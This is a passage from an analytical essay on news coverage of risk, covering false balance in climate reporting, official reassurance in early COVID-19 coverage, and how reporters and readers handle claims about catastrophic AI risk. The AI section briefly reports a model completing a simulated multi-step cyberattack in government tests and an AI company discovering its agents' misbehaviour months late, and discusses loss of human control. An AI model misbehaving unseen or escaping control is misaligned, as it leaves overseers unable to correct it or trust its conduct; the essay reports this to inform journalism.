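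The 53% is a share of only the stories that discussed the causes of climate change, and nearly half of the sampled stories didn't. The 179 balanced stories made up 28% of the whole sample. The figure is easy to misquote, and Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Climate Discourse*, describe it as a share of news articles in major American newspapers.

The same study found that 78% of 367 stories about what to do gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that newspapers had misrepresented the science but objected that the study mixed up what the science says with what ought to be done. That objection seems right. A climate scientist can work out how much burning a tonne of coal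 warms the planet, but whether to tax the coal also depends on costs and on who should bear them. The 53% is therefore better evidence of false balance than the 78%, though it includes stories from the early 1990s, when the IPCC was still unsure how much of the observed warming people had caused.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed human causes. Balanced stories began to outnumber them in 1990, when government officials replaced scientists as the most cited sources and a small group of sceptics became prominent. Many American newspapers were closing their science sections around then, but the study didn't test whether the closures contributed to the shift.

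False balance has since declined a great deal. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% presented human activity as the main one. About 6% gave natural causes equal standing, and 4% denied or played down the human role. In the three American newspapers, 25 of 437 articles were falsely balanced, again about 6%.

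The comparison with the earlier 53% is rough, because only the New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both studies and the newer one also counted letters and editorials. These differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Maxwell Boykoff worked on both studies, and he and his colleagues now say it is time to retire blanket statements about "balanced" climate coverage.

The remaining inaccurate coverage looks more like editorial opinion than a habit of quoting both sides. At Canada's National Post, 20% of articles denied or minimised the human role in climate change, about twice the share that were falsely balanced. The three least accurate newspapers all lean right. Coverage was least accurate in 2010, after hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, but 82% of that year's articles still matched the scientific consensus.

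American newspapers lost a large part of their staff over the same period, so a shortage of reporters doesn't necessarily produce false balance. A likely reason is that the consensus became quick to report. The IPCC's assessments and the 97% figure work like an information subsidy, because a reporter with ten minutes can say what climate scientists think without reading their papers. Lack of time probably does more damage on subjects where nobody has summarized expert opinion for reporters.

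Aronczyk and colleagues describe a growing tendency to attack climate solutions instead of denying that people are warming the planet. Opponents argue that someone else should act first, that nothing will work, that minor changes are enough, or that every solution has serious drawbacks. McAllister and colleagues measured only what articles said about the causes of climate change, so an article that blamed human activity would have counted as accurate even if it gave equal standing to a feeble argument against wind power.

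### Which press releases newspapers used

A study of published articles alone can't show which messages reporters ignored. *The Diffusion of a Debate* (Wetts, 2019) therefore compared press releases with news coverage. It used 1,768 releases about climate change that businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups issued between 1985 and 2013, and all 34,948 articles on the subject in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today up to 2014.

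Plagiarism-detection software flagged any string of at least eight words that closely matched one in another text. Wetts checked every match by hand, because two texts can share a phrase, such as the full name of the UN climate convention, without one drawing on the other.

| Type of press release | Share used by at least one newspaper |
|---|---|
| Opposed climate action | 14.0% |
| Supported climate action | 7.2% |
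| From business coalitions and trade or professional associations | 15.7% |
| From all other organisations | 9.1% |
| From the largest businesses | 16.0% |
| From the smallest businesses | 3.6% |
| From scientific and technical organisations | 2.9% |

The figures for opponents, supporters and business size are estimates that hold the other measured factors constant. The rest are simple percentages. The average for all organisations was 9.8%.

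Wetts published the main results in a journal in 2020. Opponents of climate action issued 10.4% of the releases and accounted for 18.4% of those that newspapers used, which is more than their share but far less than half. Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) presents the results as support for the view that newspapers often give two sides equal weight when one has little backing, but the imbalance was milder than that. Wetts told a reporter for DeSmog's *Mainstream News Prioritises Big Business and Opponents of Climate Action* (2020) that more than 80% of even the businesses' statements supported action. If 80% of all the releases did, newspapers would have had to use opponents' releases nearly eight times as readily to quote both camps equally, but they used them about twice as readily.

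Wetts tested two kinds of explanation, journalistic norms and organisational power. If reporters feel they need an opposing voice, and few organisations oppose action, each opponent has a better chance of getting into the paper. The results fit this norms explanation. Opponents kept their advantage after Wetts adjusted for an organisation's industry, size and wealth. They also had it in the liberal New York Times, so the conservative Wall Street Journal can't account for it. But Wetts acknowledges that opponents may have written more emotional or appealing releases. Some supportive releases were also dull. One electricity company announced its second five-year commitment to cut emissions voluntarily, which an editor might skip regardless of her views on climate change.

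An organisation's power could win it coverage through money, economic importance or authority. Organisations with larger assets or revenue didn't get detectably more coverage. Economic importance fits the results better, since reporters may treat the views of a huge employer, or of a coalition that speaks for a whole industry, as news because those businesses can affect many people's jobs. Having more staff to promote a message doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because large charities and government agencies got less coverage than small ones.

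Authority didn't help organisations get coverage in the way Wetts had expected. Polluting industries got no extra coverage, and she suggested to Courthouse News that reporters no longer see them as disinterested. Scientific and technical organisations did worst. This is only limited evidence that reporters overlook scientists, because the group included companies such as Ball Aerospace, and educational organisations did about as well as everyone else. Scientists also announce many of their findings in journals, which a database of press releases would miss.

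The norms and the power of large businesses may both matter, since each advantage remained when Wetts accounted for the other. Her design can't establish that either one caused the coverage.

Wetts found no sign that opponents' advantage had faded since the mid-2000s. This finding and the seemingly contradictory one from McAllister and colleagues can both be right, because a newspaper can accept that people are warming the planet and still quote a trade association against a carbon tax. Her evidence for no decline is also weak, because newspapers used only about 32 of the opponents' releases over three decades. Dividing so few cases into earlier and later periods could easily hide a moderate change.

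### What readers conclude

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether two opposing quotations mislead people who have also been told what share of experts holds each view. Nearly 400 Americans each read one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

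The economists agreed by 93% to 2% that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. For statements with such lopsided support, people who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less than people who saw only the numbers, and were less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided, as they were by 38% to 36% on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

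The effects were modest, but the participants could see the exact percentages, whereas many news stories give readers only the quotations. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder to* (2022) describes three experiments in which people also gave lower estimates of scientific agreement on climate change after seeing two sides presented as equally valid. Reminding participants of the broad consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. Stating the proportions therefore helps, though Koehler's results suggest it doesn't completely undo the effect of the quotations.

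It is much less certain that perceived agreement leads people to support action. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that correcting people's view of the consensus changes their beliefs about the climate and how much they worry, which then raises their support for public action. They found evidence for this in an experiment with 1,104 Americans.

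Većkalov and colleagues tested the idea on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree moved their estimates of that agreement by almost half a standard deviation, a substantial change. Belief in climate change rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and worry may not have increased at all. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and any indirect effect through beliefs and worry would probably be very small. The participants volunteered online and about two-thirds had degrees, so many may have already known the figure. Reading one short message is also very different from following the news for years. Still, there is much better evidence that false balance distorts people's views of what experts think than that it weakens their support for climate policy.

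### How divided AI researchers are

Quoting one person from each side is misleading when experts are split 97 to 3, but not when they are split evenly. A critic who accuses a newspaper of false balance about AI therefore has to say how experts are split, and on which question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, January 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, which is close to an even split. The median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for a third.

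The group of researchers whose median estimate was higher had been asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing the same outcome in any way, so many of these answers are probably rough impressions. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and the survey dates from autumn 2023, so opinions may well have changed since.

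The choice of experts also matters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports the results of a forecasting tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran in 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. It isn't obvious whom a reporter should trust more, because building AI systems and forecasting the next eighty years are different skills.

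On some questions about AI risk, most experts are on the same side. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small, but a story that gave the opposite view equal weight would have misrepresented this group.

Suppose a reporter has room for two quotations about extinction. Quoting one researcher who puts the risk above 10% and one who puts it below would reflect the 2023 survey fairly well. Quoting someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone and someone who calls the idea science fiction would not, though the story would look just as balanced. The average answer to the survey's most general question was about 16%, so at most 18% of those who answered it could have said 90% or more, even if everyone else said zero. The typical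 respondent thought extinction unlikely but possible enough to worry about, and neither of the two extreme quotations expresses that view.

A sentence giving the range of answers would help more than a third quotation. The reporter should also summarise the answers carefully. Because the median was 5%, she could truthfully write either that most of the researchers thought extinction unlikely or that half of them gave it at least a one-in-twenty chance. Critics who think the press exaggerates catastrophe would prefer the first statement and those who think it neglects catastrophe would prefer the second, but readers need both.

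### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fossil fuel companies had an interest in making the science look unsettled. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, that oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups drew up at the American Petroleum Institute. They wanted to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. One proposed measure of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which reporters would have increased by quoting both sides.

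Climate reporters could have avoided much of the false balance in their coverage by distrusting what the fossil fuel industry said about the danger. That rule doesn't work for AI, because several company leaders warn of the danger themselves. A reporter who ignored everyone with a financial interest in AI would miss some of the most alarming warnings as well as some of the most optimistic promises.

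The AI debate more closely resembles the later climate arguments, which accept the danger and attack the remedy. An AI executive might say that the technology could end humanity but that strict rules in one country would only give China the lead. He may be right about the rules, but a reporter who pairs him with a professor who doubts the extinction risk presents two sides of the wrong question and leaves that claim unchallenged.

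The evidence for climate change also differs from the evidence for AI risk. Thermometer records go back to the nineteenth century, and scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, so they could check sceptics' claims. The most serious AI risks concern systems nobody has built yet. A survey of AI researchers mostly records forecasts, whereas the climate consensus summarises thousands of studies of things scientists have measured. Even if 97% of AI researchers agreed about extinction, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the agreement among climate scientists.

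Climate science around 1990 is therefore a better comparison than climate science today. Scientists understood how greenhouse gases trap heat, but they couldn't yet tell from the temperature record how much warming people had caused. A newspaper had good reason to quote serious sceptics then and much less reason by 2002. Reporters covering AI need to notice when the evidence on a question has changed, and a newsroom with no specialist will probably notice late.

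Some narrower questions about AI risk are already settled. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated multi-step cyberattack, so a story that gave equal standing to the claim that no AI model can do this would be false balance in the strict sense. Whether AI will one day escape human control is still an open question, and a reporter can fairly quote informed people who disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates well-documented harms from more theoretical ones, and could help reporters tell settled questions from open ones with little extra work, as the IPCC's reports do for climate.

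Wetts's results about business may also carry over, particularly to debates about AI rules. If newspapers give the most attention to organisations that seem important to the economy, the largest AI companies and their trade associations will get more than their share. Polluters got no such advantage, she argues, because reporters saw them as interested parties. An AI executive who warns about his own product can seem less self-interested than an oil executive, even when the rule under discussion would cost his company just as much.

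## Pandemics and reliance on official reassurance

False balance exaggerates disagreement among experts. Reporters can also make the opposite mistake and report only the views that people in authority hold. The political scientist Lance Bennett called this "indexing" in *Toward a Theory of Press–State Relations in the United States* (1990). He argued that journalists match the range of opinion in their stories to the range of opinion among officials. When officials agree, outside critics get little space, however good their case. Bennett's example was the New York Times's coverage of American policy towards Nicaragua in the 1980s, in which criticism largely followed the level of opposition in Congress.

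False balance and indexing need opposite remedies. A reporter who has learned from climate coverage to trust the main scientific bodies will avoid false balance but is more prone to indexing. That trust works well when those bodies are summarising decades of measurements, but in January 2020 health agencies had only a few weeks of patchy reports from China.

### Coverage from January to March 2020

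The New York Times published its first report on the new virus on 6 January. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The pandemic and the information network* (2020) recounts that the newspaper's staff in Hong Kong had so little expert information that one of them walked the streets estimating how many people weren't wearing masks. The article quoted a professor who assumed that the virus didn't spread very easily. Six days later, Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, read that line aloud on his podcast and said, "I don't know why you should assume that yet."

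Several writers later collected the early coverage. PJ Media's *Wrong From the Start* (2021) is a conservative attack on the press that lists only embarrassing headlines. The Dispatch's *Did the Media 'Minimize the Risk' of Coronavirus Early On?* is a fact check that compares news reports with official statements. Molloy (2020), writing for the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, recorded what American officials were saying by late February.

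| 2020 | In the news | From officials and outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 January | The Washington Post says it is too late to avoid multiple American cases. Vox says travel bans don't work | Saad Omer of Yale writes in the New York Times that there is no excuse for not preparing for the worst |
| 25–28 January | Medical correspondents on ABC and NBC rank flu as the bigger threat for now. BuzzFeed tells readers to worry about flu instead | Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, says the risk is low but "could get much worse". The head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls the immediate risk low |
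| 30–31 January | Vox tweets that this won't be a deadly pandemic | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency. A CDC representative says the virus isn't spreading in American communities |
| 5–8 February | The New York Times runs "Who Says It's Not Safe to Travel to China?" Kelsey Piper writes in Vox that it is too soon to reassure anyone | David Agus, a professor of medicine, says on CBS that the virus won't cause a major issue in the United States |
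| 25–28 February | American networks publish many more stories about the virus | Nancy Messonnier of the CDC says the question is when it will spread, not if. President Trump calls the risk "very low" and the press hysterical |

Lists of bad headlines can't show how common reassurance was, because they leave out the good ones. Vox, for example, published Piper's warning within a week of its reassuring tweet. The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* also points out that critics quoted a cropped version of that tweet.

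Some headlines were more reassuring than the officials' own statements. The CDC's director spoke of the *immediate* risk, and Fauci added that things could change. Both statements were about that week, but the headline "Don't Worry About the Coronavirus" was advice about the future that the officials had not given.

The comparison with flu had a similar flaw. In late January the CDC counted 15 million American flu cases that season and two cases of the new virus. Those counts were accurate but were little help in predicting March. If ten people have a virus on 1 February and infections double every four days, about 328,000 people will have caught it by 1 April.

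Peacock, Mittenthal and colleagues, in *Examination of Mainstream News Network Coverage of the Novel Coronavirus*, counted 1,844 stories that five American networks published from 1 January to 11 March. Coverage jumped around 21 January, with news of the first American case, and again on 25 February. There was no lull in between, even though Google searches fell after 31 January and didn't pick up until 24 February. Peacock and colleagues connect the second jump to Senate debates over emergency funding, but Messonnier gave her warning on the same day. Either explanation fits indexing, since coverage grew once people in government were openly treating the virus as an American problem. This is only weak evidence for indexing, though, because the researchers recorded which places the stories covered, not how worried they sounded or whom they quoted.

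### The BBC in February

*How did UK media get the threat of Covid so wrong?* (Georgalakis, 2020) examined 238 articles about the virus that BBC News published online in February 2020. The word "ventilator", singular or plural, appeared once. The articles rarely mentioned protective equipment for health workers, and the main story about shortages concerned face masks for dentists. Meanwhile, 39 articles mentioned the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship carrying 78 British passengers.

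Articles repeatedly carried the message from the government and the National Health Service that the service could cope. This looks like indexing, although Georgalakis doesn't use the term and instead thinks newsrooms assumed that shortages happen in other countries. China appeared in 199 of the articles and Italy in 40, but reporters seldom asked whether British hospitals could do what Chinese ones were doing.

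The absence of the word "ventilator" is a crude measure, because an article could discuss intensive care without using it. The figures also come from a short opinion piece about a study that Georgalakis had not yet published. Still, those 238 articles would have given readers little reason to ask how many patients British hospitals could ventilate, which became a central question that spring.

### How much was money to blame?

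Peter Kafka, who covered the media for Vox, interviewed journalists that April about what had gone wrong. In a passage that The Dispatch quotes, he reported that they "most often turned to experts and institutions for information" and passed on what they heard. Vox was among the outlets under attack, so Kafka had some reason to prefer a forgiving explanation. Liberal Currents' *Can We Afford Freedom of Press in a Pandemic?*, another defence of the press, says much the same.

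The New York Times and the BBC are rich newsrooms and also repeated the official reassurance, so a shortage of money probably wasn't the cause. The BBC had 30 science, health and environment journalists as early as 2005, and its coverage suggests that specialists can share the official view too. Georgalakis quotes one of its health and science correspondents as saying that "pandemic is just that – a word".

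Newsroom finances better explain other failings in pandemic coverage. Stover (2020), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that half of American newspaper journalists had lost their jobs in 15 years, while the big national papers and cable networks were doing well. As a result, many communities heard little about the outbreak near them. New Orleans had one of the country's highest infection rates before most national reporters noticed. According to Project Information Literacy, newsrooms also announced pay cuts and layoffs as the pandemic unfolded, but these cuts came too late to explain headlines from January.

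Which news desk covered the virus probably mattered more than the size of the budget. Stover mainly complained that White House reporters dominated the coverage and gave the president's statements too much space. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Sunday political shows barely raised the virus with the Democratic presidential candidates, perhaps for fear of seeming to politicise it. A writer for the Science Media Centre, which helps British journalists find scientists, thought science and health reporting was excellent but doubted that the habits of political journalism suited a subject with so many unknowns.

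Official error alone did a lot of damage. In late February Forbes told readers that they did not need masks and that masks might raise their risk of infection. The article drew more than 4.5 million views, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. In early April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended face coverings for everyone. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), an essay by a psychiatrist, attributes the mistake to a habit in medicine of treating unproven measures as ineffective. Few good trials had tested masks, so health agencies said that masks didn't work. A better-staffed newsroom would have had more time to notice this error, but its reporters would still have relied on the same agencies for information.

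The uncertainty was also real. The essay notes that on 20 February, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3% chance that the world would have 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days before that forecast. Investors and forecasters had strong reasons to get this right and weren't constrained by newsroom budgets, so it seems harsh to expect reporters to have known.

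Fear of causing panic had the same effect. City Journal quotes the head of the WHO, who was reluctant to say "pandemic" partly because the word could amplify "unjustified fear and stigma". KBIA, a Missouri radio station, describes a reporter who wanted to avoid alarming people while covering a ship with a possible outbreak near New York. He found that the local mayor had quoted the CDC as calling the ship a "below low-risk situation", and then tried to get a better sense of the danger.

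Nobody has measured the relative importance of these causes. The evidence points mainly to official error and real uncertainty, and suggests that staffing determined how quickly an outlet recovered. In The Open Notebook's *Editors' Roundtable* (2020), an editor whose small team had thousands of competitors thought it lucky that many of its reporters had covered infectious diseases for years.

### Early warnings and false alarms

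Some journalists did warn people early. Helen Branswell, who covers infectious diseases for the health publication Stat News, began writing about the outbreak in January 2020. "I didn't know that it was going to trigger a pandemic," she said in the Columbia Journalism Review's *‘A Press Conference Would Be Nice’* (2026), but she knew that it could. On 6 February, Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but that nobody could rule it out, then wrote an article urging people to stock up on essentials. Her forecast was wrong, but readers who followed her advice had food at home.

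In February 2020, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called preparing for the coronavirus a civic duty. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000 cases, nearly all in three West African countries. Slate Star Codex defends her because she had said only that the outbreak might become a catastrophe, and because warnings like hers may have helped contain it. That defence is reasonable, but it would also excuse someone who warned about everything. A science journalist quoted in ISOJ (2021), from a conference on online journalism, recalled an editor joking that some of their colleagues had predicted five pandemics when only two had occurred.

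The amount of coverage can alarm people even when each article is careful. In the spring of 2026, hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, spread among passengers on a Dutch cruise ship, and three people died. Branswell said in mid-May that the outbreak was insignificant for public health "unless you were on that ship". But the coverage was overwhelming, and she thought readers would reasonably take that much reporting as a sign of serious danger. When she published an article saying that the outbreak was serious but not the start of a pandemic, a critic accused her of playing it down, apparently without reading as far as the third paragraph.

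Officials gave reporters little help this time. The CDC posted its first notice at about 9:30 one evening without alerting its press list. When Branswell asked to speak to a particular expert there, her request went to another department, which referred her to the State Department. Public relations firms sent her many offers of "experts", some of whom had never published anything on hantavirus. Reporters had relied too heavily on official reassurance in 2020, but many would have welcomed it in 2026, when it would have been correct.

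### Two hosts on Fox News

It is hard to tell whether reassuring coverage caused deaths, because people who already think a virus is harmless may choose a host who agrees. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) approached this problem by comparing the two most popular programmes on American cable news, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*. They ran back to back on Fox News, had about four million viewers each and had covered similar subjects in similar ways during 2019. Their coverage diverged in early 2020. Carlson gave much of his 28 January programme to the virus and kept warning about it through February. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March both were treating it as a serious threat.

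The researchers, who also include Christopher Roth and David Yanagizawa-Drott, first surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over. Hannity's viewers said they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding crowds, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes. Carlson's viewers said they had started three to four days earlier than those other viewers. These answers relied on memory, and cautious people may already have preferred Carlson.

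The researchers used county records to look for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with what people thought of either host. For each area, they took the number of households with a television on during Hannity's hour, excluding those watching Fox, and multiplied it by Fox's share of the local audience at other times of the evening. They used the result to predict how much more an area watched Hannity than Carlson, since more people will end up watching Hannity where Fox is popular and many people happen to watch television at that hour. They then tested whether areas with a larger predicted difference had more deaths, adjusting for each of the two measures separately and for income, age, health, politics and much else.

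In areas where the audience leaned one standard deviation more towards Hannity, a fairly large difference, COVID-19 deaths were 26% higher by 28 March and 38% higher by 4 April. The timing also fits. The gap between the programmes was widest in mid-February, the gap in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases peaked in mid-March, and the effect on deaths followed.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for the same local characteristics but used actual viewing, gave a difference of 4% on 28 March. The researchers give reasons to think this figure is too low, but the method that produced an estimate more than six times larger deserves some caution, because it assumes that television habits affected deaths only by changing who watched which host. The percentages apply to one plus the number of deaths,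 a common way of handling counties with none, so they are rough where deaths were few. The study compares the two programmes, so it can't separate the harm Hannity did from the good Carlson did.

Both programmes are opinion shows, which do little reporting, so the results don't transfer directly to newspapers. But viewers treated them as sources of fact. In a separate experiment, participants chose a clip to help them guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and could win a gift card if they guessed correctly. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of viewers of its liberal rival MSNBC picked an opinion programme over a news programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

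Carlson is also an awkward example for anyone who wants journalists to defy officials. He was right about the danger when many agencies were playing it down, but he later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that China had made the virus as a weapon.

### Reporting a danger before the proof arrives

Slate Star Codex argues that journalists should ask medical experts how confident they are, rather than try to make better medical judgments themselves. Even a reporter with two other stories due has time to ask. An expert who says that a virus "probably won't" become a disaster might mean a 40% chance of disaster or a 1% chance. If experts had put the chance at 10%, an accurate headline would have been that there was a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

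The philosopher Huw Price makes a related argument about AI. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from a rule of safety engineering, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. The arithmetic is simple. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss would be $100 billion, the bar is 1%. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the bar falls to 0.01%. (This assumes that the precaution always works. If it works half the time, the bar doubles.)

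Price accuses two publications of forgetting the rule in the summer of 2023. The journal Nature ran an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. A week later, the Washington Post called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared the worriers to a religion. Price concentrates on Nature because it has more authority in science and was giving its own opinion. He writes that its editors were contradicting leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, and couldn't have had the expertise to do so with the certainty that the stakes demanded. He argues that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, though he doesn't claim that Russell is right. He compares this to an emergency room, which treats many healthy people to avoid missing one heart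 attack.

Price uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. Managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk closer to one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

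The obvious objection is that this rule would let any frightening story justify any precaution, because the bar for acting drops to almost nothing if the imagined loss is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an unimaginably large reward. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply seems correct but incomplete. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times his aviation figure, although it covers most of a century rather than a single flight. However, the 0.38% has no support comparable to the accident records behind the aviation figure.

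A more practical objection is that speculative alarms also do harm. They can use up attention, stigmatise people and make readers less likely to believe the next warning. Nature's editors also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price answers that societies can attend to present and future dangers together, and that rules for AI will have to deal with both. But he admits that limited time and money force choices, and a newspaper with one AI reporter can't cover both in the same week.

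A newsroom faces a different trade-off from a safety engineer because it decides first what to investigate and then what to print. Price's rule is a good reason to lower the threshold for investigating a danger, but no reason to lower the standard of evidence for printing a story about it. Assigning a reporter to a danger with a 2% chance of killing millions costs a few weeks' wages, and if nothing comes of it, the newsroom has not frightened the public. Branswell worked this way in January 2020 when she treated the outbreak as something to watch.

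Piper's February article is a good model for reporters once they have something to print. She separated what was happening from what might happen, explained why the official counts were probably too low, and described how bad things could get without claiming that they would. She could give clear advice despite her uncertainty about the virus, because buying some extra food was cheap and would do no harm if she was wrong. Advice about AI is harder to give because an individual reader can't do much about loss of control, and the measures that governments might take, such as halting the training of new models, cost far more than buying extra food.

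### Who can reassure the public about AI

In February 2020, the people with the authority to calm the public about the coronavirus mostly worked for health agencies. They made serious mistakes, and some served politicians who wanted calm, but they had no commercial interest in the virus. With AI, the company that sells a model usually knows the most about it. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests, but they need access to the models.

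A repeat of February 2020 seems unlikely for now on the largest question, whether AI could end in catastrophe, because several AI company leaders and President Trump openly disagree about it. Bennett's theory predicts that such a split will produce open argument in the news, and it has. Indexing is a greater risk on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model is safe enough to release, because often only the company has the evidence and there may be no rival authority to quote.

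A company's statement that it has seen no dangerous behaviour has the same weakness as early COVID-19 case counts, since either could mean that there was little to find or that nobody had looked properly. Stover wrote in March 2020 that true infections were at least ten times the confirmed number because most people couldn't get a test. Americans who heard that their county had no cases concluded that they were safe. Similarly, OpenAI learned of some of its agents' misbehaviour only months after it happened.

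AI also differs from a pandemic in ways that make the reporter's job harder. Epidemiologists in 2020 could draw on SARS, Ebola and the 2009 flu pandemic, whereas there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate the chance of one. Doctors in any city could see for themselves when patients began to arrive, but outsiders often can't see what a model does inside a company's network. The spread of the virus disproved the reassuring headlines within about ten weeks, while mistaken reassurance or alarm about AI could go uncorrected for years.

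## What news framing does to public opinion

If a newspaper overstates or understates the danger of AI and nobody corrects the error for years, the harm depends on how readers respond. An article may change what they believe, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI. It may also change how much weight they give that danger when they judge a policy, or lead them to act by signing a petition or voting differently.

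Framing selects and emphasizes some considerations over others, so one would expect it mainly to change how much weight readers give each one. Suppose a reader is judging a law that would halt the training of new AI models. She rates both the danger of AI and the economic cost of a halt at 6 out of 10, but gives danger 40% of the weight and cost 60%. Her verdict is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.2, so she opposes the law. If an article convinces her that the danger is a 7, her verdict rises only to −0.8. An article that teaches her nothing new but leads her to swap the two weights raises it to +1.2, and she supports the law. To win her support without changing the weights, a newspaper would have to raise her danger score above 9.

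Experimental evidence is limited. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments. Artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies.

### Catastrophic headlines and the distraction hypothesis

Critics such as Lennard argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

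Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups.

The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines, compared with reading nothing.

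| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31, could be chance |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
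| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

An effect of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay put. On a five-point scale, which spans four points from end to end, that is 7% of the range. The effect on the ten-point scale was about half as large relative to its range, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction sets a stricter standard because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if headlines had no effect.

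The catastrophic headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing harm today. In Study 1, they made people think it was more capable, but the comparison group had read nothing, so any bad news about AI might have had the same effect.

One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. This may have been a contrast effect, in which a deepfake seems less serious next to the end of humanity. But in Study 3, ratings on the same question rose slightly. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every harm, while participants in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. A small distraction effect on this question is still hard to rule out.

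A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every risk highly. They can give both extinction and biased hiring software a 9, but newspapers have a limited number of reporters and legislatures have limited time, and many of the critics are worried about how those are used. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Their results are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms. Counts of published articles are more direct evidence of whether those headlines displace other stories, and most published articles still concern present harms.

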